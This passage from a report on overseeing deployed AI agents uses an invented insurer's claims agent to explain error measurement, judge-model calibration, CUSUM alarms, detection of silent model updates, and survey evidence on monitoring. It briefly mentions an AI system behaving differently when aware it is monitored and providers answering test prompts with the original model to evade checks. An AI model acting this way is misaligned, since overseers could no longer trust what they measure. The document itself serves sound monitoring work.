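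The formula can also underestimate how often the agent succeeds when errors cluster in the same claims. If every step failed on the same 1% of claims, perhaps because their invoices were illegible, the agent would settle the other 99% correctly.

Longer tasks raise the same difficulty. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's risk of failure might be roughly constant for each minute the task would take a person. Doubling a task's length would then square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes Ord's later conclusion that the risk appears to decline as a task goes on.

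That paper warns that the decline could come from averaging over different tasks. Suppose half the insurer's claims are simple, with a 0.1% risk of error at each step, and half are hard, with a 2% risk. The average risk at the first step is 1.05%. After 50 steps, most of the hard claims have already gone wrong, so the average risk among the remaining claims is about 0.63%, although no claim has become safer. The insurer should therefore measure success on whole claims, separately for simple and hard ones, rather than infer it from the reliability of single steps.

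### How far fixed versions and change control can help

One could reply that many of these failures come from poor discipline and could happen to any software. The insurer could keep the agent on a dated model version, give it only the tools it needs, enforce the payment limit outside the model, test every change before release, and stop staff from loosening the agent's permissions. On this view, the claims agent would then be little harder to oversee than a conventional program.

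Good evidence supports part of this argument. Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes on OpenAI's endpoints. When Facchini repeated the test after five weeks, three of the five unchanged model versions showed no detectable difference. The three Claude Code faults of spring 2026 did not affect Anthropic's API, the direct connection developers use to build their own agents, so an insurer running its own agent through the API would have avoided them. Anthropic's remedy was largely better change control, with a broad set of tests for every system prompt edit and gradual releases for riskier changes. One of the broader tests showed that the instruction to write less caused a 3% drop, which weeks of earlier testing had missed.

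The insurer could go further and run an open-weight model on its own machines. It would then decide when the model changes, and could avoid much of the variation from sharing a provider's servers. In Han's experiments, a small model with its randomness switched off gave the same decision on every run. The insurer would need the equipment and staff, and might have to accept a less capable model.

| Source of change | Would a fixed version and strict change control deal with it? |
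|---|---|
| New model version | Yes, until the provider retires the old one |
| Provider's servers, filters and default settings | Only if the insurer runs the model itself |
| Instructions, tools and permissions | Mostly, if software enforces the limits and every edit goes through tests |
| Variation between runs | Partly, because repeated tests can measure it but not remove it |
| Memory | Only if the insurer restricts what the agent stores or regularly clears it |
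| Prices, weather and the mix of claims | No |

The argument therefore holds for most deliberate changes to a narrow agent. It is weaker for an agent like Claude Code, whose users set many of its permissions and constantly find new uses for it.

Even for the claims agent, change control misses changes outside the configuration, such as a flood that brings in unfamiliar claims. If the error rate then rose from 1% to 3%, the agent would make 30 wrong decisions a day instead of 10. The version history would show no edits, the agent would still pass its tests on stored claims, and every payment and refusal letter would go out on time.

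## Whether monitoring can detect harmful change in time: data pipelines and statistics

To notice the errors that follow a flood, the insurer has to record what the claims agent did, choose decisions to check, establish which were wrong, and distinguish a real increase in errors from chance. This takes time, and the agent settles another 1,000 claims every day in the meantime.

### Recording what the agent did

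The records of one storm claim are spread across several systems. The model's provider logs the request and the answer, the weather service logs the lookup, and the bank logs the payment. Participants in the NIST workshops had trouble with logging across scattered systems, and Rao and colleagues cite research showing that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent in a large system at the same instant. If two systems' clocks differ by a few seconds, the insurer's trace may show the agent paying before it looked up the policy, even though it looked up the policy first. Giving each claim a single identifier and including it in every call avoids much of this confusion.

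The trace also has to record the configuration used for the claim. If a manager edits the instructions on Monday afternoon and errors rise on Tuesday, staff can't compare the claims handled before and after the edit unless the traces show which instructions applied to each one.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, list ten kinds of record that a reviewer needs to reconstruct a trading agent's decision. They found no study that captures all ten. Researchers most often recorded the agent's stated reasoning and confidence, which are weak evidence of why it acted, and least often reran a decision on identical inputs. An invented example compares the agent's own records, which show 3,000 shares, with the broker's statement, which shows 2,800. The insurer should likewise compare its agent's log with the bank's record of payments.

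An alarm can come well before anyone knows what to fix, because even a good trace may not show where an agent went wrong. Ren and colleagues cite a test on failed runs by groups of agents, in which the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2%.

Traces of insurance claims also contain addresses, bank details and photographs of people's homes. One workshop participant asked how to review logs "in a privacy preserving manner". Even with names removed, timestamps and details of an agent's activity can help an outsider identify the customer. The insurer could replace names and account numbers with codes, store the key separately and delete photographs after a fixed period. Claims handlers would have to review the file before then, while they can still check whether the photographs support the claim.

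### Choosing cases and finding out which were wrong

At five minutes a claim, staff can check 50 decisions a day in about four hours. They should pick these at random after the agent has decided, so that it cannot detect beforehand which decisions will be checked. Rao and colleagues relay a warning that an AI system may behave differently when it is aware of monitoring.

A random daily sample of 50 claims contains, on average, only one wrong decision every two days, so the insurer may prefer to check a larger share of the difficult claims. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 claims each day are storm claims, and the agent gets 2.8% of them wrong and 0.8% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 1%. If staff checked 25 of each, they would find errors in about 1.8% of the sample on average. To estimate the overall rate, they have to count each storm claim in the sample as four claims and each other claim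 as 36.

Participants in the workshops also complained about missing "ground truth", another name for outcome labels. According to research that Rao and colleagues cite, these are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" once a system is in use. A customer might appeal a month after the agent refuses a valid claim, but a fraudster will not report that a forged invoice was paid. An insurer that relied on appeals would therefore notice a rise in wrongful refusals but not in wrongful payments. Customer surveys have a similar bias, since participants expected only unhappy customers to answer them.

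The labels also need to be more accurate than the agent. If claims handlers mislabel 1% of files in each direction, an agent that is wrong 1% of the time will appear wrong about 2% of the time. Having two handlers label some of the same files would show how often they disagree, though not how often they make the same mistake.

### Correcting for a judge model's mistakes

A judge model can grade every claim, but the share it flags is not the agent's error rate. The judge in the earlier example catches 90% of wrong decisions and flags 5% of correct ones. When the agent's error rate is 1%, it flags 0.90 × 1% + 0.05 × 99%, or 5.85% of all claims. If the error rate doubles to 2%, the flagged share rises only to 6.7%.

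Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the distortion with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the version for failure rates:

true error rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

For the claims agent, (0.0585 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) gives 1%, and a flagged share of 6.7% gives 2%.

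The formula requires the judge's catch rate and false-flag rate, which the insurer estimates by comparing the judge's grades with human labels on the same files. This step, called calibration, makes the method imprecise when errors are rare. If the insurer estimated the false-flag rate at 5% when it was really 6%, the formula would turn a true error rate of 1% into an estimate of 2.2%. Even if the insurer calibrated the judge on 500 correct decisions and then had it grade every claim for a month, the estimate would be uncertain by about 2.2 percentage points in either direction, almost entirely because of the calibration. Reducing that to half a point would take human labels on about 10,000 correct decisions. With that many labels, the insurer could measure the error rate directly to within 0.2 points and wouldn't need the judge.

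Real calibration sets are often much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. It wrongly labelled the other three dissimilar pairs as similar, which is compatible with a false-flag rate of anywhere between about 0.7% and 9%. That uncertainty may be acceptable for measuring something common, but not for measuring a 1% error rate.

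A judge's accuracy can also depend on which model it is grading. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) scored judges on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. If researchers calibrate the judge on one model and reuse that calibration for the other, the corrected comparison can rank the worse model higher with high confidence. An insurer that replaced its agent's model would therefore have to recalibrate the judge before comparing the two versions.

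The judge is more useful for deciding which claims people should check. It flags about 59 a day, and staff who checked them would confirm about nine wrong decisions, or about 18 if the agent's error rate doubled. Checking the flagged claims would give staff most of the information they would get from labelling all 1,000, for little more work than checking a random sample of 50.

This works only if the judge keeps catching 90% of errors. If the agent began making a new kind of mistake that the judge always missed, the number of confirmed errors would stay at nine. Staff should therefore also check some of the claims that the judge did not flag. If they checked 25 of these at random each day, they would normally find an error about once in five weeks. If the agent began making ten new errors a day that the judge missed, they would find one every three or four days.

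### The cumulative sum test

Once labels start to arrive, the insurer has to decide how many errors are too many. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test keeps a running score that rises with each wrong decision and falls slightly with each correct one. Hospitals often use it to monitor surgeons, as *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes.

Suppose the insurer wants to detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%. Each label changes the score by the natural logarithm of the result's probability at a 2% error rate divided by its probability at 1%. A wrong decision raises the score by ln(0.02 ÷ 0.01), or 0.693, and a correct one lowers it by ln(0.99 ÷ 0.98), or 0.0102. The score can't fall below zero, and the insurer raises an alarm when it reaches 5.

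About 68 correct decisions cancel out one wrong one. At an error rate of 1%, there are 99 correct decisions for each wrong one, so the score keeps falling back to zero. At 2%, there are only 49, so it climbs. The average change per claim is −0.00312 at 1% and +0.00391 at 2%. Wald's standard approximations then give the average number of labelled claims before an alarm, where *h* is the threshold:

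- claims needed to detect the rise ≈ (*h* − 1 + e^(−*h*)) ÷ 0.00391 = 4.007 ÷ 0.00391 ≈ 1,020
- claims between false alarms ≈ (e^*h* − *h* − 1) ÷ 0.00312 = 142.4 ÷ 0.00312 ≈ 46,000

| | All 1,000 claims labelled each day | 50 labelled each day |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to detect the rise | 1 day | 20 days |
| Additional wrong decisions by then | 10 | 200 |
| Average time between false alarms | 46 days | 2½ years |

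The same test, applied to the errors that staff confirm among the claims the judge flags, would take a little over a day to detect the change and would raise a false alarm about every seven weeks.

These figures are approximate because the formulas treat the score as if it stopped exactly at 5, when a wrong decision can carry it well past that. *Real-Time Nonparametric Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Settings* (2018) points out that ignoring this overshoot makes false alarms look more frequent than they are. After correcting for it, detecting the rise takes about 1,100 claims, and false alarms are about 58,000 claims apart. The formulas also assume that errors are independent, that the true starting rate is exactly 1%, and that the score is at zero when the change happens.

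The time to a false alarm also varies widely around these averages. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that it roughly follows an exponential distribution, in which early alarms are common. With 50 labels a day, the insurer has about a 30% chance of a false alarm in the first year, even though the average time to one is two and a half years. It could instead choose its threshold by simulation, as *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* proposes for hospitals. It would simulate many years of claims at a 1% error rate, record the highest score in each year, and set the threshold at the score that only, say, 5% of those years exceed.

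Changing the threshold affects false alarms much more than detection delay. Raising it from 5 to 6 nearly triples the time between false alarms but adds only about 260 claims to the delay. An insurer with 50 labels a day might sensibly lower the threshold to 3. It would then detect a doubling in about 10 days instead of 20 and have a false alarm every three or four months.

The test is slow because a single claim provides little evidence. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same theory to detecting when a model starts making things up. There, each token (a word or part of a word) supplies about 3.5 units of evidence. A labelled claim supplies 0.0039, so it takes almost 900 claims to match one token.

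Larger increases are easier to detect. The next table keeps the threshold at 5 and the sample at 50 a day.

| New error rate | Labelled claims before an alarm | Days | Additional wrong decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2,900 | 58 | 290 |
| 2% | 1,020 | 20 | 200 |
| 3% | 420 | 8 | 170 |
| 10% | 80 | 2 | 150 |

The number of additional wrong decisions varies much less than the delay, because a severe fault causes more of them each day but staff find it sooner. With this sample, the insurer should expect roughly 150 to 300 before an alarm, whether the fault is mild or severe.

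CUSUM updates with each claim rather than each hour, so it works the same way on a quiet day and after a storm. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) warns that many monitoring systems instead use averages in which old data lose weight after a fixed time. With such an average, a setting that suits 1,000 claims a day may not suit 10,000.

Some monitors don't need outcome labels. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes CUSUM alarms that are trained on successful runs alone and go off when an agent's behaviour becomes surprising. These can raise an alarm sooner, but like the population stability index, they measure only whether something is unusual, which doesn't establish that it is wrong.

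### Late labels, uncertain baselines and a wet winter

If the insurer learns whether a decision was right only from appeals that take 30 days, detection always takes 30 days longer. With 50 labels a day, the insurer would then need about 50 days to detect a doubling of the error rate, and by that time customers would have received about 500 additional wrong decisions. Even with a label for every claim, detection would take a month.

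Hospitals have the same difficulty when they count an operation as failed if a bad outcome follows within, say, 90 days. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) suggests that hospitals can benefit from charts that use the time of each outcome. Similarly, the insurer could compare the number of appeals made within a week of a decision with the usual number. But early appeals may not be typical of all errors, so a rise in them is better treated as a reason to check more files.

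Some workshop participants asked whether anyone had established a baseline. Even a measured baseline may be wrong. If the insurer found ten errors in 1,000 claims at approval, the agent's true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If it were 1.5%, the test would raise an alarm about every two months although the agent hadn't changed. The insurer could re-estimate the baseline from its first few months of live claims, but it would then treat any fault present from the start as normal.

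A change in the mix of claims can also look like a decline in the agent. If a wet winter raised storm claims from 10% to 60% of the total, the overall error rate would double from 1% to 2%, even if the agent still got 2.8% of storm claims and 0.8% of other claims wrong. A risk-adjusted CUSUM compares each decision with the error rate expected for that kind of claim, so it would probably not raise an alarm, although twice as many customers would be receiving wrong decisions. The insurer should therefore run an unadjusted CUSUM as well, to detect harm to customers that doesn't come from a decline in the agent.

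### Failures too rare to count

A record with no failures only puts an upper limit on an agent's true failure rate. If an agent fails in 1% of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 cases without a failure rule out only rates above about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In general, *n* cases without a failure rule out rates above roughly 3 ÷ *n*, a shortcut called the rule of three.

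Suppose the claims agent sends one customer's bank details to another in one of every 10,000 claims. To rule out a rate that high, staff would have to check 30,000 cases without finding a leak, which would take 600 days at 50 a day. A leak would occur about once every ten days, but staff would check only one in 20 cases, so they would find the first one after an average of 200 days. By then, the agent would have leaked about 20 customers' details.

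Labelling more claims would help, but even labelling every claim would reveal the first leak only after it had happened. A simple program could instead check the account number in every outgoing letter against the customer's file before the letter is sent. Such checks work for failures the insurer can describe in advance. For other failures, the agent's permissions determine how much damage it can do.

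### Detecting silent updates to hosted models

The insurer wouldn't have to wait for wrong decisions if it could tell that the provider had changed the model. *You've Changed* (2025) showed that developers could detect such changes by comparing linguistic features of text a hosted model wrote at different times. Later methods are cheaper and more sensitive.

Chauvin and colleagues also tried their test of first-word probabilities on 290 deliberately altered versions of five open models, some with only one extra training step. Most providers don't reveal these probabilities, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues developed a test that needs only the models' answers (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). They look for prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely, because a tiny change in the model will then determine which one it produces. They monitored 53 live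 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One provider confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one.

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by the tools it tends to choose. It gives the model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and records which one the model picks. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the case where a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. It measures how unlikely each answer would be if it came from the advertised model and counts the answers that are too unlikely.

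| Method | Accuracy in tests | Cost | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-word probabilities | 0.915, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | A provider that reveals the probabilities, as 23% of endpoints on one large gateway do |
| Evenly divided prompts | 0.90 on the same scale | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | At least one such prompt, which the researchers found for 78% of 131 endpoints |
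| Tool choices | Distinguished all 630 pairs of different models, with no false alarms on 36 identical pairs | 1,000 requests to each model | A trusted copy of the model |
| Surprising answers | Detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with false alarms on at most 6.9% of audits | Less than $0.16 for 200 requests | The advertised model's weights |

Cost is therefore not an obstacle, but more frequent testing produces more false alarms. If the insurer ran a test every hour with a 5% false alarm rate, it would get about 438 false alarms a year. Chauvin and colleagues dealt with this by requiring a result at least 12 standard deviations above normal, and they found less than one suspected change per endpoint a year.

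What counts as a false alarm depends on the purpose of the test. Wang and colleagues tested whether the provider was serving the advertised model, regardless of any system prompt it had added. Their test wrongly reported a different model in 7% of cases where the provider had only added a system prompt, compared with 67% and 53% for two earlier text-based methods. The insurer might prefer the more sensitive methods, because a new system prompt can also make its agent worse, as one did in Claude Code.

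The last two methods suit the insurer less well. It doesn't have the weights of its provider's model, and if it buys directly from the developer, it has no other official copy to compare against. It could still compare the model's current answers or tool choices with ones it saved earlier.

Some changes escape these tests. *API-TAIL* simulated a provider that answered 10% of ordinary requests with the previous version of a Qwen model. It detected the substitution 69% of the time when one company hosted the old version, but never when the developer hosted it. Faults that affect few requests are also hard to find. The routing error at Anthropic in August 2025 initially affected 0.8% of requests for one model, so an hourly check would have encountered it about once every five days. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and answer them with the original model, though this could damage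 its reputation if customers found out.

These methods can prompt the insurer to rerun its 1,000 stored claims within a day or so of a change to the model. The insurer can then learn, long before appeals arrive, whether the agent's work has got worse. The methods can't detect problems caused by a flood or an out-of-date price list, because neither changes the model.

### When an alarm comes too late

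How quickly the insurer has to detect a fault depends on how much harm it will accept. If it will accept 100 additional wrong decisions, it has ten days to detect a doubling of the error rate. The CUSUM test needs about 1,020 labels, so staff would have to check about 100 claims a day instead of 50. They could also lower the threshold or use the judge model to choose which claims to check.

Monitoring therefore suits most of the claims agent's errors. They happen often enough to measure, no single one costs more than $1,000, and the insurer can reopen a wrongly refused claim and pay it. A few weeks' delay harms the affected customers, but the insurer can search its traces for similar decisions and correct them.

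It suits the agent much less well in a case like the 500 forged claims in one night, when the money may be gone before staff label the first claim. A limit on total payments per hour would prevent most of that loss without any labels. The insurer also needs to prevent leaks of bank details, since it can't retrieve them afterward.

Agents that make a few large decisions are the hardest to monitor statistically. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) replayed recorded runs of tool-using agents in sequences of four tasks. One monitor raised an alarm in 31 of the 48 sequences, after an average of 2.7 tasks, and raised none in the other 17 before the records ended. The paper concludes that such short periods require limits on access and checks while the agent works, in addition to monitoring. If the insurer used an agent to move its reserves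 between banks four times a year, it could lose the money on the first transfer, before it had any outcomes to learn from.

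## Why continuous oversight is rare outside banking

If the invented insurer checked 50 decisions a day, it could expect to detect a doubling of its claims agent's error rate in about 20 days. The checks would take about four hours of staff time a day, which is manageable for a company settling 365,000 claims a year. Yet few organisations seem to do anything similar, and there is little evidence that anyone, including banks, routinely monitors AI agents continuously. The common view that banks monitor their models continuously and hardly anyone else does is partly true of older statistical models, although hospitals and health insurers report more monitoring than this view suggests.

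### Surveys of organisations that use agents

Four surveys published in 2026 are relevant to this question: one by the consulting firm Deloitte, McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026*, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* and Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026*.

| Survey | Who answered | Who ran or paid for it | Result for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, all involved in their organisation's AI work | Deloitte | 21% say they have a mature governance model |
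| McKinsey | People responsible for AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations | McKinsey | About a third reach level three or higher, out of four, for governance and controls |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Enterprises | Token Security, which sells tools for managing agents' access | 59% monitor mainly at intervals |
| Osterman Research | 750 people at organisations in the Americas, Asia-Pacific, Europe, the Middle East and Africa | AvePoint, which sells data-governance software | 21.1% can't account for unsanctioned agent activity |

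None of these results shows how many agents companies measure in use. Deloitte's examples of mature governance include real-time monitoring, clear limits on what an agent may decide, and a full record of its actions. A company might therefore report mature governance because it has a thorough policy, even if it measures nothing, or answer no despite excellent monitoring because it hasn't settled those limits. The Cloud Security Alliance's figure comes closest because it concerns monitoring itself, but monitoring at intervals could mean checking a sample of decisions with known outcomes every week or reviewing which systems the agent can reach once a year.

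The results also depend heavily on definitions and on who responds. In McKinsey's survey, about 8% of organisations reported an AI-related incident, while 65% in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey reported at least one incident involving agents in the past year. All four sponsors sell services or software to companies worried about their AI, so they have an interest in finding a gap.

Executives' confidence is weak evidence of oversight too. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 68% of organisations were highly confident that they could see all their agents, yet 82% had discovered unknown ones in the past year. Surveys would be more useful if they measured how many of a company's agents had their live decisions compared with correct outcomes in the past month, and recorded who acted on the results.

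Many deployers would have to build part of the equipment for monitoring their agents themselves. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index give the user a detailed trace, and another six give a summary of the agent's reasoning. Twelve either have no usage monitoring or only warn users who reach a usage limit. For many of the business products, the public documents don't make clear whether a customer can monitor individual runs. Four products that act on their own have no documented way to stop them. These counts don't show how many deployers monitor their agents, because a deployer can add its own logging and a maker may offer more than it publishes.

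### Hospital figures and hospital interviews

Hospitals report much more monitoring, at least of predictive AI, which estimates things like a patient's risk of deteriorating. In the American Hospital Association's 2024 technology survey, 79% of the hospitals using these models had evaluated or monitored at least some of them after putting them into use, and 58% had done so for all or most of them. Another 18% didn't know. Only 3% named nobody as accountable for evaluating the models, and 74% named more than one person or group.

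The question behind these figures covered any evaluation after launch, so a hospital that checked each model once, a month after installing it, could give the same answer as one that checks every week. The figures could therefore be high even if continuous monitoring is rare outside banking.

For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 clinicians, computer scientists, hospital data specialists and legal experts. Nearly all knew that models get worse over time, but none described a structured, well-funded plan for maintaining them, even at large teaching hospitals. One physician said that their institution deploys a tool and, at some later point, compares its performance with the published results. The chief informatics officer of another medical centre recalled that about five years earlier it had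 monitored nothing, and that it had started with annual checks.

When the researchers asked who should do this work, people tended to name somebody else. One computer scientist thought that machine-learning researchers don't know enough about hospitals to do it, and that hospital IT staff are too busy with old software. Each group can assume that another is doing the work, which helps explain why it goes undone even though nearly every hospital can name an accountable group. The study is small and recruited people partly through personal contacts, so it can't show how common the problem is.

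Both sets of evidence mostly concern older models, and hospitals have since moved quickly to newer ones. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that the share of hospitals using generative AI rose from 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025. The most common use is writing up a doctor's conversation with a patient, and 30% of hospitals use AI to draft requests for an insurer's approval. Richwine and colleagues warn that such fast adoption probably makes effective governance harder to develop.

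Checks before release seem to be more common than checks afterwards. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports interviews with 25 health-system executives, 92% of whom said their organisation evaluates outside AI tools before deploying them. Only 11 of the 25 had a data platform or other environment for these evaluations. The rest may rely on a short pilot or the vendor's own tests, and would have trouble repeating an evaluation after the vendor changed the model.

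### Health insurers and federal agencies

In late 2024 and early 2025, sixteen US states surveyed 93 health insurers, most of them large, under their authority to examine insurers. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) reports that 63 of the 88 companies that answered a question about drift (about 72%) test their models for it. On a separate question, 59 companies reported that they audit their models and 25 that they do not. One insurer tracks changes in the data and the model, examines which inputs drive the predictions, checks that the results stay fair, and tests the model on data it hasn't seen.

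Nearly 92% of the insurers surveyed have governance principles for AI in line with those of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state insurance regulators, according to the association. The share that tests for drift is about 20 percentage points lower. This difference is a rough measure of how much more common it is to have a policy than to check a model.

It may understate that difference. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, by DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues, reports that 84% of companies, or about 78 of the 93, already applied AI. Since 88 companies answered the question about drift, at least ten of the answers probably describe plans or general policy. But the states agreed not to use the answers to judge a company's compliance with the law, which reduced the incentive to exaggerate.

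The survey also covered ordinary statistical models and didn't separate out agents. It is also weak evidence about a company like the invented insurer, which sells home insurance. In NAIC's earlier survey of home insurers, 70% used AI, planned to or hoped to, but regulators first focused on testing when they later surveyed health insurers.

Rao and colleagues note that M-25-21, a White House budget office memorandum on the use of AI, requires US federal agencies to carry out continuous monitoring. They also cite a warning that many agencies "lack critical capacity regarding algorithmic oversight". Together, these points suggest that agencies received the duty before they had the staff to carry it out, though they don't establish how many government systems anyone measures.

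### Do banks monitor their agents?

There is good evidence that banks lead in overseeing credit scores and similar models, which examiners for years expected them to validate and monitor under SR 11-7. The evidence is much weaker for agents. McKinsey found that financial services and the technology, media and telecommunications sector had the most mature AI practices overall. *McKinsey’s 2026 AI Trust Survey Discovery*, by the AI vendor Oriserve, reports that 41% of financial firms reached level three for governing agents. If this second-hand figure is right, most financial firms are still below that level, and they are only modestly ahead of the average of about a third. Financial services also includes companies other than banks.

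SR 26-2 excludes AI agents, so banks no longer face regulatory pressure to monitor agents in particular. Proposals to extend banks' methods to agents have so far produced simulations and worked examples, but no results from agents in service. Banks could probably start monitoring agents sooner than most hospitals, because they have staff and procedures that most hospitals lack, but none of the surveys shows how many banks have started.

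### Laboratories and aircraft

Continuous oversight is well established in some fields outside banking, but not for AI. Airlines must inspect and maintain each aircraft for as long as it flies. If a type of aircraft turns out to have a dangerous fault, the regulator can order every operator to fix it. Several people interviewed by Owens and colleagues wanted something similar for medical AI. One suggested the equivalent of a car's service manual, with a check for drift every three months.

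Another pointed to hospital laboratories. A US federal law on clinical laboratories requires a hospital to check for itself that a test works locally, even if the FDA has approved the test. The laboratory must have a named director, and inspectors visit it.

A hospital can have a director who is responsible for its blood tests but nobody who is clearly responsible for its sepsis model. The hospital's budget, patients and competitors are the same in both cases, so they can't fully explain the difference. The law might explain it, but blood tests are also easier to check. Staff can test a sample whose value they already know, but they have no equivalent check for a sepsis model's prediction about a patient who might or might not have become ill.

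Inspection doesn't guarantee that faults are caught, either. One interviewee had worked at an institution whose laboratory computer system produced wrong results for six months. The fault was found only because a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

The table sets out how these fields differ. The sections after it use these differences to test the common explanations.

| Field | Outside checks after approval | Who does the work | How errors come to light |
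|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' older models | Examiners review them | Independent validators | Defaults and trading losses |
| Hospital laboratories | Inspectors visit | Staff under a named director | Samples with known values |
| Aircraft in service | Regulators inspect and can order repairs | Maintenance staff | Inspections and reported failures |
| Hospitals' AI | Few, except for medical devices | Often unclear | Often by chance |
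| Health insurers' models | State examiners can demand information | Depends on the company | Appeals and unexpected costs |

### Examiners and the risk of knowing

Banks and hospital laboratories will eventually have to show their results to someone from outside, which may explain why they keep monitoring. This explanation fits health insurers less well. State regulators have long had the power to examine them, yet 25 companies said that they don't test for drift. Perhaps that power makes little difference until examiners regularly ask about drift testing.

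An outside examiner also changes the legal risk. Owens and colleagues argue that hospitals can benefit from "strategic ignorance", because the law doesn't always hold an institution liable for harm it can say it never knew about. A hospital that measured its sepsis model every week would create a record of when it learned of a problem. Participants in the NIST workshops likewise told Rao and colleagues that organisations lack incentives to report incidents. A bank under SR 11-7 couldn't protect itself through ignorance, because examiners treated the failure to check a model as a fault in itself.

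The interviews make it plausible that fear of liability keeps hospitals from monitoring, but they don't show how often it is the deciding reason. A state could test this by barring plaintiffs from using hospitals' monitoring results in court. If many more hospitals then began to monitor, that fear had probably been holding them back.

US bank regulators have accidentally set up a test of the broader explanation. Since April 2026, examiners are no longer supposed to criticise a bank merely for departing from the model guidance. If banks validate their older models much less over the next few years, examiners were probably the main reason they had been validating them. If little changes, banks may find the results useful, or may just be keeping the departments they already have. They may also expect a later government to restore the old policy, so a year or two of unchanged practice wouldn't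 settle the question.

### Staff whose job it is

Banks and hospital laboratories make specific people responsible for oversight. A bank employs people to find fault with its models, and a hospital laboratory has a director. In McKinsey's survey, organisations that made a specific role or team responsible for AI had an average maturity score of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those with no clearly accountable function.

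That doesn't prove that appointing someone improves oversight, because organisations that already take AI seriously are more likely to appoint someone. The lack of an appointee also doesn't easily explain why continuous oversight is rare in hospitals, since nearly all of them name a responsible group. Oversight may depend on whether anyone has paid hours for the work and the authority to suspend a model. SR 11-7 called for both influence and competence, and a committee that meets quarterly may have little of either.

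Organisations also struggle to find and keep competent people. One of the hospital specialists described hiring junior engineers, training them, and losing them to better-paid jobs. In McKinsey's survey, nearly 60% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as the main barrier to responsible AI practices, up from about 50% a year earlier. Participants in the NIST workshops had trouble finding qualified staff, and one warned that organisations without enough experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence".

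Careful hospitals may be more likely both to appoint a full-time AI monitor and to measure their models. To isolate the effect of the appointment, researchers could follow hospitals that appoint a monitor because of a new rule or grant, and compare the change in how many models they measure with the change at similar hospitals that make no appointment.

### Losses that show in the accounts

Banks monitor trading models, which can lose money within a day, but they also monitor credit models, whose full results take a year or more to arrive. Quick losses therefore can't be the only reason banks monitor their models.

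The difficulty of spotting a model's failures may help explain why continuous oversight is rare in health care. Patients are already ill, so when one gets worse after a wrong prediction, doctors often can't tell whether the model made a difference. A model may also fail mainly for one group of patients. One interviewee described how several nurses could each see a single failure, months apart, and never realise that the failures formed a pattern.

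However, Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes older survey data in which hospitals were more likely to report local evaluation if they used models to predict inpatient risks than if they used them to automate billing. If financial risk drove testing, we would expect the opposite, because billing mistakes directly affect a hospital's income. The researchers suggested that hospitals may wrongly regard administrative uses as less risky.

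An insurer has more financial reason to look for errors that lose it money than for errors that save it money. Suppose the claims agent begins to make ten additional mistakes a day, each worth $300. If it pays claims that it should refuse, the insurer loses $3,000 a day, and the finance department has good reason to investigate. If it instead refuses valid claims, the insurer keeps $3,000 a day until customers appeal, which some never will, and the fault looks like an improvement in financial results.

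The state regulators already know which health insurers use AI to detect fraud and which use it to help refuse treatment requests. If they asked separately about testing for each use, they could see whether insurers check more carefully for the errors that cost them money.

### Who holds the records

A bank that lends money also collects the repayments, so it eventually learns whether a credit score was right. The invented insurer is nearly as well placed because it holds the claims, payments and appeals. A hospital is often in a worse position, because patients go elsewhere and someone else owns the software. Among hospitals using generative AI, 85% have models from outside developers other than their patient-records supplier. Some of the 25 health-system executives said they struggle to validate AI built into a vendor's platform.

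Participants in a workshop described by Rao and colleagues said that they can't see what an outside application does with their data. According to research that Rao and colleagues cite, developers don't know how customers use their models unless the customers tell them, activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't lawfully share without consent, and vendors' privacy promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. Workshop participants also mentioned the "streetlight effect", in which people search where data are easy to get. For example, a hospital that receives only uptime figures from its vendor may end up monitoring uptime.

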